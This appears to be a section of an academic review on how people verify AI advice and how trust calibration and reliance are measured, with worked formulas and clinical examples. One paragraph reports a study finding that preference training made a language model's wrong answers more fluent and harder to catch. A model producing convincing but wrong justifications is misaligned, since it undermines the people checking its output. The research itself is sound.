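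Fok and Weld think that in most real tasks an explanation can at most reveal a fatal flaw, as when a lung cancer classifier highlights an artefact outside the lung. They give two reasons why this seldom helps enough. Advice can be plausible but wrong, as with the film review, so there is no visible flaw. It can also be right for the wrong reason, and then a person who spots the flaw may reject a correct answer. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to solve the case from scratch and has saved no time.

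Some questions are comparative. If an AI labels one of three exits as the nearest and draws the route to it, people can see that the exit is reachable but not that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest routes to all three. Recommending one drug over two others is also a comparison, so a clinician can't verify the recommendation from a drill-down that shows only the case for the chosen drug.

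Other questions have no answer yet. If a program estimates that a patient has a 30% risk of sepsis, a nurse can check that the temperature and blood pressure are correct, but nothing on the screen can show whether the patient will fall ill. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes. (This is one reason why Fok and Weld would judge reliance by what a person could expect beforehand instead of by the outcome.)

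Verification also depends on what the person checking knows. Psychologists found that a group needs only one member with the right answer to solve a mathematical problem, provided that member can demonstrate it and the others know enough to recognize it. A trainee who can't yet distinguish a simple reflection from a complex one can't verify those labels, even after opening every code in a session.

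### Faithfulness and verifiability

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's verifiability matters more than its faithfulness, which many researchers treat as the main requirement. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, and verifiable if people can use it to check whether the prediction is right. People often solve a problem by intuition and construct an argument afterwards. Others can use that argument to check the answer, even though it doesn't describe how the person found it. By contrast, the complete list of weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful but almost useless for checking a prediction.

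Both cases have counterparts among the psychotherapy systems. A list of the phrases that raised or lowered CORE-MI's empathy score would be faithful, but a therapist couldn't tell from it whether she had been empathic. The explanations in Kamaleddin and colleagues' system may not be faithful, because a second model writes them after the scoring. But if one cites a moment when the therapist interrupted a crying client, she can check the transcript. Accompanying evidence may be more useful than a component prediction for judging a single case.

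Samek and Müller (2019) argue for faithful explanations in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They compare some models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was reading the questioner's reactions. One prize-winning image classifier recognized horses partly by a copyright watermark on many of the horse photographs, and the competition's organizers overlooked this for years. Samek and Müller point out that an explanation can reveal such a fault from a single image, whereas accuracy tests need large datasets and may still miss it.

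But the classifier was right about the watermarked horses. A user who discovers the watermark learns little about whether this photograph shows a horse, but a lot about how the classifier will do on photographs without watermarks. Samek and Müller also hold that explanations help medical experts verify decisions, but their Clever Hans cases involve researchers auditing models, not doctors deciding about patients. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's capabilities over time. A clinician who wants to learn where a system fails therefore needs to see the predictions it really used, even if they don't help her much with today's patient.

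### How much a check adds

Suppose a system's advice is right with probability $a$. A clinician checks the evidence and rejects wrong advice at rate $s$ and right advice at rate $f$. After rejecting it, she works out the case alone and is right with probability $h$. The final decision can be right in three ways: she accepts right advice, she rejects right advice but reaches the right answer anyway, or she rejects wrong advice and finds the right answer. Team accuracy is therefore

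$$a(1-f) + afh + (1-a)sh.$$

Suppose the system is right 80% of the time and the clinician 70%. If her check leads her to reject 60% of wrong advice and only 10% of right advice ($s = 0.6$, $f = 0.1$), the team is right $0.72 + 0.056 + 0.084 = 86\%$ of the time, which is better than either alone. If the check is uninformative and she rejects 30% of all advice ($s = f = 0.3$), the team is right $0.56 + 0.168 + 0.042 = 77\%$ of the time. She would have done better to accept everything, because each arbitrary rejection replaces an 80% chance of being right with a 70% chance.

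Rearranging the formula gives the condition for a check to improve on accepting everything:

$$\frac{s}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{1-h}{h}.$$

In this example the right-hand side is about 1.7, so the clinician must be at least 1.7 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. If the system is right 95% of the time, this minimum ratio rises to about 8. The good check above has a ratio of 6, so with the better system it would lower accuracy from 95% to about 94%. As systems improve, checks have to distinguish right from wrong advice better to be worth making, because there is more right advice to reject by mistake.

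Fok and Weld give an extreme example of how even a very poor adviser can help if its answers are easy to verify. In it, an image classifier is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let a person tell whether it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would be right $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82\%$ of the time with its help.

The formula assumes that after rejecting the advice, the clinician is equally likely to be right whether the advice was right or wrong. This overestimates accuracy if the cases the system gets wrong are also hard for her. If $h$ fell to 0.5 when the advice was wrong, the 86% would become about 84%. The formula also assumes more than two possible answers. When there are only two, rejecting one means choosing the other, and accuracy is $a(1-f) + (1-a)s$.

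Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, provide some data on the first assumption. At Google DeepMind, an AI research laboratory, they had people and an AI system check the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The system was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was low. The accuracy of the human majority vote was also lower on those 280, at 71.3% compared with 80.6% overall, which suggests that people and the system had trouble with some, but not all, of the same sentences.

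### Later tests of verifiability

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment that gives a rough idea of $s$ and $f$ in practice. The experiment showed eight claims to each of 208 online participants. Every claim came with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents that participants could open. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. If choosing more research counts as rejection, then $f = 0.27$, $s = 0.64$ and the ratio $s/f$ is 2.4. If people are right 70% of the time on their own, a check this good is worth making only while the system's accuracy is below about 85%.

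The researchers had balanced the AI's certainty across right and wrong verdicts, so it couldn't have helped participants tell them apart. Seeing a written explanation also made no difference to how much participants relied on the AI. They could still have been helped by the documents, the plausibility of the claims and what they already knew. Since every participant could open the documents, the experiment can't show how much having them helped.

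Jain and colleagues compared ten versions of an assistant for sentences the AI had rated with low confidence. Some versions gave the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, while others gave only search results and quotations. Participants over-relied on the versions with verdicts and confidence scores. Search results and quotations alone helped them when the AI was right and didn't harm them when it was wrong. Accuracy was 91.3% when the AI rated the high-confidence sentences and people with this evidence rated the rest, compared with 89.3% for people without assistance and 87.7% for the AI alone.

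This supports Fok and Weld but fits drill-down less well, because participants did best when they saw the evidence without the AI's conclusion, whereas a clinician who drills down starts from the conclusion. As participants became more practised, the evidence also stopped helping, and the versions with verdicts made them less accurate. A single-session experiment would not have shown this change.

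Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured verifiability directly. Their score averages how often readers reject wrong answers and how often they accept right ones. It gives equal weight to cases readers would have misjudged without the justification and cases they would have judged correctly. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. In their experiment, 19 students each judged solutions to competition mathematics problems, eight with a language model's reasoning and eight with only the answer. The students judged 83.6% of the bare answers correctly and 80.9% of those with reasoning. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, too few to show that the reasoning made the students worse, but the result suggests that it added little for people who could already do the problems.

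The rest of their results come from language models acting as readers, whose judgements agreed only moderately with the students'. Justifications from more accurate models were no easier to verify, and were often harder. For one small model, the readers caught 72% of the hard-to-spot wrong answers before the developers trained it on people's preferences and 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made all the answers more fluent, including the wrong ones. Rewording the justifications didn't help. Readers did better only when the justification included information from elsewhere, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the problem or the results of an external fact-check. A therapist could use the recording as that outside information by comparing a code with what she hears.

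### What ten spot checks can reveal

A therapist won't listen to every utterance in a 50-minute session, but she might check ten codes. Suppose that 20% of the codes are wrong, she picks ten at random, and she recognizes any error she hears. The probability that she finds no errors is $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$, so about one time in nine she would wrongly conclude that the system was flawless.

Ten clean checks rule out, at 95% confidence, only error rates in the codes above about 26%. That limit is the error rate $e$ at which ten checks would all come back clean 5% of the time, so $(1-e)^{10} = 0.05$ and $e \approx 0.26$. She would need 59 clean checks to bring the limit down to 5%. The estimate is not much more precise if she finds errors. Two errors in ten checks are compatible with an error rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

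A random sample also consists mostly of common codes. The therapist may hear "uh huh" four times, labelled correctly each time, and no complex reflections. CORE-MI's accuracy varied greatly from code to code, so she would learn more by checking ten reflections than ten random utterances, provided she didn't apply the result to the rest of the report. She can also combine checks from several sessions. After six sessions she would have about sixty checks, from which she could learn something useful about the system but still very little about any one session.

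The error rate of the codes doesn't show whether the summary is wrong. In CORE-MI, errors can cancel out, fall on codes that a score doesn't use, or affect a component with little weight. The summary may also be true by a wide margin. Suppose a report says that most of a therapist's questions were open, and the true share is 80%. If the system mislabels a fifth of the open questions and a fifth of the closed ones, it will on average report $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$. That is 12 points too low, but "most" is still correct. If the true share were 51%, a single wrong label could make the statement false.

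This makes it risky to reject a summary because of one wrong component. Suppose a system's summaries are right 80% of the time, and 15% of the components are wrong beneath a right summary and 25% beneath a wrong one. These numbers are invented, but a similar pattern is plausible for a system such as Rong and colleagues' X-ray model, which often reached the right diagnosis from doubtful findings. If a clinician checks ten components and rejects the summary when she finds any error, she will reject 94% of the wrong summaries but also 80% of the right ones. If she is right 70% of the time on her own, team accuracy falls to 74%. If she rejects only when she finds three or more errors, she rejects 47% of the wrong summaries and 18% of the right ones, and team accuracy rises to 82%.

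She has the same evidence both times. To choose the better rule, she needs to know how many errors the underlying predictions usually contain when the summary is correct, and she can't learn that from a single case.

### The cost of checking

Checking advice takes time, and so does solving the cases where the clinician rejects it. Suppose the advice is 80% accurate, the good check described above takes two minutes, and solving a rejected case takes ten. Over 100 cases, the clinician spends 200 minutes checking. She rejects 20 pieces of advice, 12 wrong and 8 right, and spends another 200 minutes on those cases. She gets six more cases right than if she had accepted everything, which works out to over an hour for each one. That may be time well spent if it catches a missed pneumonia, and a poor use of time if it corrects a point on a feedback report.

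*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) formally models the same trade-off. A person can either accept the AI's answer or make the effort to solve the problem herself. If the effort outweighs the expected gain in accuracy, a rational person will accept the answer even when she knows she is more accurate than the AI.

The main experimental evidence comes from five studies with 731 participants, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Participants had to pick a maze's true exit from four candidates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. Because the researchers set the error rate, the results don't depend on how good AI was in 2022.

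In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. A highlighted route clearly reduced over-reliance only in the largest. In the smallest, people could solve the maze about as quickly as they could check the route, so the route saved them little time. The second study replaced the highlighted line with written directions ("left, up, right, up"). People over-relied more with the directions than with the line, and apparently as much as with no explanation. The directions contained the same information but were tedious to trace through the maze.

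Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the errors as obvious as they could by coloring the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong suggestion. Each person saw three wrong suggestions, so the group made 45 judgements. Even if those judgements were independent, a true acceptance rate of about 6% would still be possible, by the same arithmetic as for the spot checks. In the fourth study, people over-relied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

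In the last study, participants could give up part of their pay for an AI that explained its suggestions. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for the explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. They seem to have known when an explanation would save them work.

These experiments are good evidence that over-reliance is partly a response to the effort of checking and not simply a bias. They are less informative about how well checking works in a clinic. In the mazes, the route shown was intact when the suggested answer was right and broken when it was wrong, because the researchers drew the correct route whenever the suggestion was correct. No advice was plausible but wrong, or right for the wrong reason, so a person who checked could hardly be misled, which isn't guaranteed with component predictions.

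Small differences in the effort of checking matter outside mazes too. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues review, only 10–28% of people clicked on links to an AI's sources. When Warren and colleagues put the documents inside the task window, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants without a written explanation did so far more often than those with one (83% against 55–57%), which suggests that some people treated the explanation as a substitute for the evidence. Participants who trusted the AI more also said they used the evidence less ($r = -0.29$), in line with Lee and See's observation that people monitor automation less when they trust it.

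*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares retrieved passages with explanations from a language model. Each helped people check AI answers more efficiently without making them less accurate. But answers the AI had synthesized were harder to validate, and people who saw the explanations relied more on those answers, possibly because accepting them was easier than checking them.

### Making people think before they accept

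A designer can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking, instead of reducing the effort of checking it. Psychologists call devices that do this cognitive forcing functions, and examples in medicine include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing functions with 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

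Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognized and suggested replacements. A quarter of the time, it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing something else. The list of ingredients is a component prediction that participants could easily verify by comparing it with the photograph. They could notice, for example, that the rice was missing from the list.

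Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation at once, one of them with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs made people click to see the AI's suggestion, decide for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. A sixth group had no AI. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to replace:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
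|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The AI's errors were visible on the screen and easy to check for, but most people didn't check. With the ordinary designs, people accepted nearly two thirds of the AI's wrong choices. Forcing them to think reduced this, but on meals where the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people without an AI.

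The forcing designs also did not raise accuracy across all meals. Since people caught more of the AI's errors, they must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply that with good advice they chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the ordinary designs. In the formula, both $s$ and $f$ went up. This tradeoff is worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, which is often but not always true in medicine.

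Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs. The one that required a click looks most like drill-down, but the click revealed the AI's suggestion, not just the evidence for it, so people had to start thinking before they saw the suggestion. In a typical drill-down, the suggestion is already visible and clicking is optional.

The benefits also varied by person. On the complete decision, which included choosing the best replacement, people who enjoy demanding thought improved from 2% to 11% correct when the AI was wrong. Those who enjoy it less went from 3% to 6%, a change that could be due to chance. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a hospital that chose the interface its clinicians preferred could end up with one that makes errors harder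 to catch.

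## How trust calibration is measured

Researchers can ask clinicians how much they trust a system, or record what they do with its advice. Several common measures of behaviour give the same result for a clinician who catches the system's errors and one who doesn't.

### Trust questionnaires

*The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, a survey of nurses, used a typical questionnaire. Respondents rate eight statements from 1 to 5, and the ratings add up to a trust score. One statement, "I would rely on AI without hesitation," concerns AI in general, so it can't show whether trust fits a particular system. It also measures reliance more than attitude. A nurse who gave it a 5 would be overtrusting any system that makes mistakes, so the highest score can't represent the best-calibrated trust.

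Other questionnaires measure trust in single cases. In *Factors Associated With Professionals' Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening*, professionals who assess autism rated their trust in the AI's decision from 1 to 7 after each video. The researchers had checked with two professionals whether the items made sense, which is not a formal validation. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* averages ratings of trust, perceived transparency, and likelihood of acting on the recommendation into one trust score. A clinician who found a recommendation more transparent would therefore score higher even if she trusted it no more. The researchers separately recorded whether clinicians accepted the advice.

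None of these scores can show calibration by itself, because nobody can say whether 5 out of 7 is too much trust in a system that is right 80% of the time. A researcher could instead ask clinicians how many of the next 100 cases they expect the system to get right. If a clinician expects a share $\hat{a}$ and the true share is $a$, then $\hat{a} - a$ is her calibration error, and a positive error means overtrust. Asking about different kinds of case also measures resolution:

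$$\text{resolution} = \frac{\hat{a}_1 - \hat{a}_2}{a_1 - a_2}.$$

In the earlier X-ray example, the radiologist who expected 80% accuracy on every film has a resolution of 0. Her colleague, who correctly expected 97% on suite films and 40% on bedside films, has a resolution of 1. These estimates reflect beliefs about accuracy, which are only part of trust, because someone can believe a system is usually right and still be unwilling to depend on it.

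Questionnaire answers also predict behaviour poorly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendation, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the people who followed the advice most were following good advice.

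### Two clinicians with the same agreement rate

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate:

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{\text{decisions that match the advice}}{\text{all decisions}}.$$

According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers have used counts like this to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance, although the two concepts differ.

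Suppose a program advises two clinicians on whether each of the same 100 chest X-rays shows pneumonia. Its advice is right on 80 and wrong on 20.

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Accepts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 of 100 |
| Clinician B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 of 100 |

Agreeing with a program as often as it is right doesn't show that a clinician's trust is well calibrated. A and B both agree with the program 80% of the time, which matches its accuracy, but B accepts 80% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, so his decisions don't distinguish between them. He correctly diagnoses 68 of the 100 films (64 where he accepts right advice and 4 where he rejects wrong advice), while A correctly diagnoses 92. B would have got 80 by accepting all the advice.

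Two separate rates reveal the difference:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong advice accepted}}{\text{all wrong advice}}, \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{all right advice}}.$$

A's over-reliance is 20% and her under-reliance 5%. B's are 80% and 20%. (In the notation of the previous section, over-reliance is $1-s$ and under-reliance is $f$.)

Many studies combine responses to right and wrong advice into one "appropriate reliance" score, the share of all cases in which a person accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. This score can mislead when most of the advice is right. If 80 of 100 recommendations were right, and a clinician who couldn't tell right from wrong ones became 5 percentage points more likely to accept any of them, he would accept about four more right recommendations and one more wrong one. His score would rise by 3 points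 although he still couldn't tell them apart.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The paper warns against reading the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

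Even the separate rates don't show whether the advice influenced the decisions. A clinician who ignored the program but was good at reading films could produce exactly A's figures. Her decisions would match the advice on 76 films where she and the program were both right and 4 where both were wrong. To measure the advice's influence, a researcher needs to know what she would have decided without it.

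### Judgments before and after the advice

The usual solution is to ask for a judgment, show the advice, and then ask for a final decision. Suppose clinicians A and B start with identical judgments. Before seeing the advice, each agrees with the program on 60 of the 80 films where it is right and 3 of the 20 where it is wrong, so each is right on 77 films without the advice. Each disagrees with the program on the other 37 films, and the program is right on 20 of those and the clinician on 17. Suppose also that neither clinician changes an answer that the program agrees with.

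The switch fraction is the share of these disagreements in which the clinician changes to the program's answer. A switches on 16 films where the program is right and 1 where it is wrong. B switches on 4 where it is right and 13 where it is wrong. Both switch on 17 of 37 films, or 46%, so this measure can't distinguish between them either.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that can, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong:

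$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to the right answer}}{\text{person wrong at first, AI right}}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right answers kept}}{\text{person right at first, AI wrong}}.$$

| Measure | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Switch fraction | 46% | 46% |
| RAIR | 16/20 = 80% | 4/20 = 20% |
| RSR | 16/17 = 94% | 4/17 = 24% |
| Right before advice | 77% | 77% |
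| Right after advice | 92% | 68% |

B's initial judgments also show that the advice made him less accurate, which his final decisions alone do not show. His initial diagnoses matched 75% of the right advice and only 15% of the wrong advice, but he abandoned 13 correct diagnoses after seeing the program's advice.

RAIR and RSR leave out every case in which the person and the AI agree from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures in this way because initial agreement doesn't clearly indicate reliance. The restriction is sensible, but it excludes the 3 films that the program and the clinician both got wrong. A missed pneumonia is equally dangerous to the patient whether or not the clinician relied on the program, and drill-down might have exposed the error.

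Researchers also use the same names for different quantities. If over-reliance includes all the wrong advice A ends up accepting, her rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where a user gives up a right answer for a wrong one, which A did once in 17 opportunities, or 6%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives a formula that divides the same count by all initial disagreements, which makes the rate 1 in 37, or 3%. Over-reliance rates from two papers are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

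For numerical judgments, such as a risk estimate or an empathy score, researchers use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{initial}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{initial}|}.$$

The weight is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice (Raees and Papangelis give this fraction upside down). If a nurse first puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, sees a prediction of 60%, and settles on 30%, the weight is $10/40 = 0.25$. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and unstable when they are close. A nurse who starts at 20%, sees 21%, and ends at 25% for unrelated reasons gets a weight of 5. An average weight of 0.5 could come from people who always move halfway to the advice, or from people who adopt it fully half the time and ignore it otherwise. The weight alone also doesn't show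 whether the change brought the estimate closer to the truth.

### Sensitivity and willingness to accept

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong from the general tendency to accept it. Let $H$ be the share of right advice that a person accepts and $F$ the share of wrong advice. Sensitivity is

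$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For A, $H = 0.95$ and $F = 0.20$, so $d' = 1.64 + 0.84 \approx 2.5$. For B, both are 0.80 and $d' = 0$. The tendency to accept is $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(F)]$, which is negative for people who lean towards accepting. A's is about −0.4 and B's about −0.8.

A researcher can use these two numbers to tell whether an interface made people more discerning or only more compliant. An explanation that raises both $H$ and $F$ may change $c$ without changing $d'$. The formula assumes that how convincing people find the advice is normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong advice. If someone accepts none of the wrong advice, as in the maze experiment with the blue line, $F$ is 0 and $z(F)$ is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the rates slightly.

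Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection theory to ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments, some of them by dermatologists and endoscopists. When people's own judgment conflicted with the AI's, they adopted the advice in 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. The 80% partly reflects a general tendency to reject advice, since people also rejected 66% of the right advice. The two averages imply a $d'$ of about 0.4. Berger and colleagues conclude that people discriminate too poorly between right and wrong advice and also use too little advice.

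Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the loss from each of these two faults. They start from the better of two policies, always following the AI or always following the person, which gives 80 correct films in the example. They then compare this with the best result anyone could get by choosing between the two on each film. If the films held enough information to settle every disagreement, that would be 97, because the clinician and the AI are both wrong on only three. Good collaboration could therefore add up to 17 correct films.

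A and B each switch on 17 films. An ideal decision-maker who switched that often would do so only when the program was right, and would score 94. The gap between 97 and 94 is the reliance loss, which comes from switching too rarely and is the same for both clinicians. The gap between 94 and a clinician's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong films. It is 2 films for A and 26 for B, so telling B to trust the program more, or less, would hardly address his problem. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 17 films that collaboration could add, so that they can compare experiments.

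This distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had found that explanations didn't improve people's answers to law school admission test questions and suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little from their judgments, so no interface could have produced much complementary performance.

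### Judging reliance by outcome or by strategy

Over-reliance and under-reliance, as defined above, depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and argue against it. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which a person relies appropriately if she accepts advice when she can expect the AI to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise.

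Suppose a person has been right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%. If she is unsure, following the AI is obviously sensible, but grading her decision by its outcome would count it as over-reliance if this were the AI's one error in 100,000. Outcome grading can also give opposite grades to identical decisions, such as when two loan applications contain the same information and receive the same prediction, but only one borrower repays.

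Outcome grading can also fail to reflect how good the final decisions are, because rejecting wrong advice counts as appropriate even when the person then gives a different wrong answer. Two people who accept all the right advice from the 10%-accurate image classifier in the previous section, and reject nearly all the wrong advice, both get almost perfect scores for reliance. But if one is right 80% of the time alone and the other 50%, their final accuracy is 82% and 55% respectively.

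Strategy grading is difficult because the grader must decide what the person could have expected. Fok and Weld list several kinds of information the person might use, including the AI's past record. Another is the case itself, as when a photographer overrides automatic exposure because she knows it is unreliable in snow. A third is the recommendation. If a system rarely raises false alarms, the person can accept its positive findings and examine only the negative ones.

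The choice of standard affects whether a clinician's reliance counts as appropriate. If the grader considers only past accuracy, clinician A should always defer to the program, since it is right 80% of the time and she is right 77%. By that standard, she under-relied on all 20 films where she rejected its advice, although she was right on 16 of them. To call her reliance appropriate, the grader must accept that she saw relevant evidence in those films and somehow estimate how much weight she should have given it.

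Outcome-graded rates are worth keeping because they avoid this problem. They need only a record of decisions and a reference answer, and bad luck on one patient matters little in a rate calculated over hundreds. But where the available information can't settle the answer, as with a prediction of future sepsis, even an ideal clinician will accept some wrong advice, so zero over-reliance is not the right target. Where a clinician can check the answer on the spot, as with an utterance code and its recording, the two standards mostly agree. Outcome-graded rates are therefore more informative about drill-down into transcripts and visible findings than about forecasts.

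### Design choices that change the results

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave a judgment before seeing the advice. RAIR, RSR, the switch fraction and the weight of advice all require this initial judgment, but asking for it also changes behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues used it as one of their forcing functions to reduce over-reliance, and people may defend an answer once they have given it. A clinician using a drill-down normally sees the system's conclusion first, so these experiments may underestimate how much wrong advice clinicians would accept at work.

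Medical researchers often have the same clinicians read the same cases with and without AI, weeks apart so that the clinicians forget the cases. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that 42 of 67 comparative studies of diagnosis used within-subject designs or had several readers interpret the cases with and without AI. Spacing the readings weeks apart lets researchers record an unaided judgment without asking for one just before they show the advice. It also adds noise, because clinicians don't always give the same answer twice.

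Few experiments include much wrong advice, so estimates of over-reliance are imprecise. A's rate of 20% was measured on only 20 films with wrong advice, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. A session of 25 cases with an 80% accurate system contains only five errors. Including more errors makes the estimate more precise, but participants may then become more suspicious than they would be of the real system. The proportion of wrong advice also affects any combined score. If half the advice were wrong and A's two rates stayed the same, she would be right 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% if she accepted everything. If only 5% were wrong, she would do slightly better to accept everything, for the reason given in the previous section.

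An experiment without feedback on outcomes can miss a benefit that would appear once clinicians learned how their patients fared. Giving feedback immediately after every case can overstate the benefit, because few clinics provide such feedback. It may also make people overreact to errors. Strong and colleagues describe studies in which trust fell sharply after clinicians saw a system make mistakes, even though it was performing within expected bounds.

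Most participants in trust calibration experiments aren't clinicians. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were lay people or crowdworkers, and seven experiments used a simulated AI. Researchers can recruit hundreds of people for such studies (the average was 309) and control when the AI errs. But the participants have little medical knowledge to check a finding against, and no patient is harmed if they accept a wrong one. Crowdworker experiments are therefore better evidence about how effort and layout affect people in general than about how often a radiologist would catch a particular error.

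The reference diagnosis may also be wrong. Suppose a clinician accepts all 80 right recommendations and rejects all 20 wrong ones, but the reference is wrong on a random 10% of films. Eight right recommendations will then look wrong, and two wrong ones will look right. She will appear to have accepted 8 of 26 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 31%, although she made no mistakes. The problem is worse for judgments such as empathy, on which trained raters often disagree. If the experts who set the reference saw the AI's output first, their errors may resemble the AI's, which makes accepting bad advice look correct.

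### Designs that can detect learning

*Practising Appropriate Trust in Human-Centred AI Design* (Degachi, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) describes calibrated trust as involving a process that corrects too much or too little trust over repeated interactions. Comparing early with late cases in one session is a first step toward measuring this process, but people may improve simply because they get better at the task or the interface.

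A more convincing design would randomly assign clinicians to see either the summary alone or the summary with the option to open the predictions beneath it. They would use the system for several weeks, and its errors would follow a pattern. At the beginning and end, both groups would judge new cases with only the summary visible. The underlying predictions must be hidden during these tests because otherwise the researcher couldn't tell whether clinicians had learned where the system fails or were verifying each case.

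With the X-ray program, the outcome would be the gap between how often clinicians accept advice on suite films and how often they accept it on bedside films. Suppose the gap grows from 5 to 40 percentage points in the drill-down group and from 5 to 15 in the other group. The difference between the two increases, 25 points, estimates how much the drill-down group learned from access to the lower levels. If that group became equally wary of advice on both kinds of film, its trust would have fallen without becoming more specific.

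To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 40%, such a study needs about 97 judgments of wrong advice at each of the two times. If a fifth of the advice is wrong, that means nearly 500 judgments each time, or about 25 for each of 20 clinicians. The study would need more than this because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. Comparing two groups or two kinds of film raises the number further.

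Researchers who measure trust calibration from clinic records need experts to review a random sample of cases that includes accepted advice. If the experts reviewed only overrides, they would miss the wrong advice that clinicians accepted.

### What researchers measure in practice

Recent reviews found little of this kind of evidence. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined, 16 measured accuracy, the most common behavioural measure. Thirteen reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance. Most measured single interactions, and Raees and Papangelis say researchers have neglected how reliance changes over time and users' ability to contest or alter the advice. They included only experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, so practice in the wider field is probably worse.

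Strong and colleagues found 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare, 57 of which explicitly measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-report, 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods, and 17 observed behaviour; some used more than one method. Only six used a calibration measure that compared trust or reliance with whether the AI was right. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, which reviews 30 years of research, likewise found that questionnaires are still the most common way to measure trust in medical AI, and that researchers haven't agreed on how to quantify the best level of trust.

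Strong and colleagues recommend combining questionnaires, observed behaviour and calibration measures, at different error rates and under time pressure. They conclude that the healthcare studies currently measure trust in too many different ways to show how much clinicians' reported trust differs from their behaviour, or in which direction.

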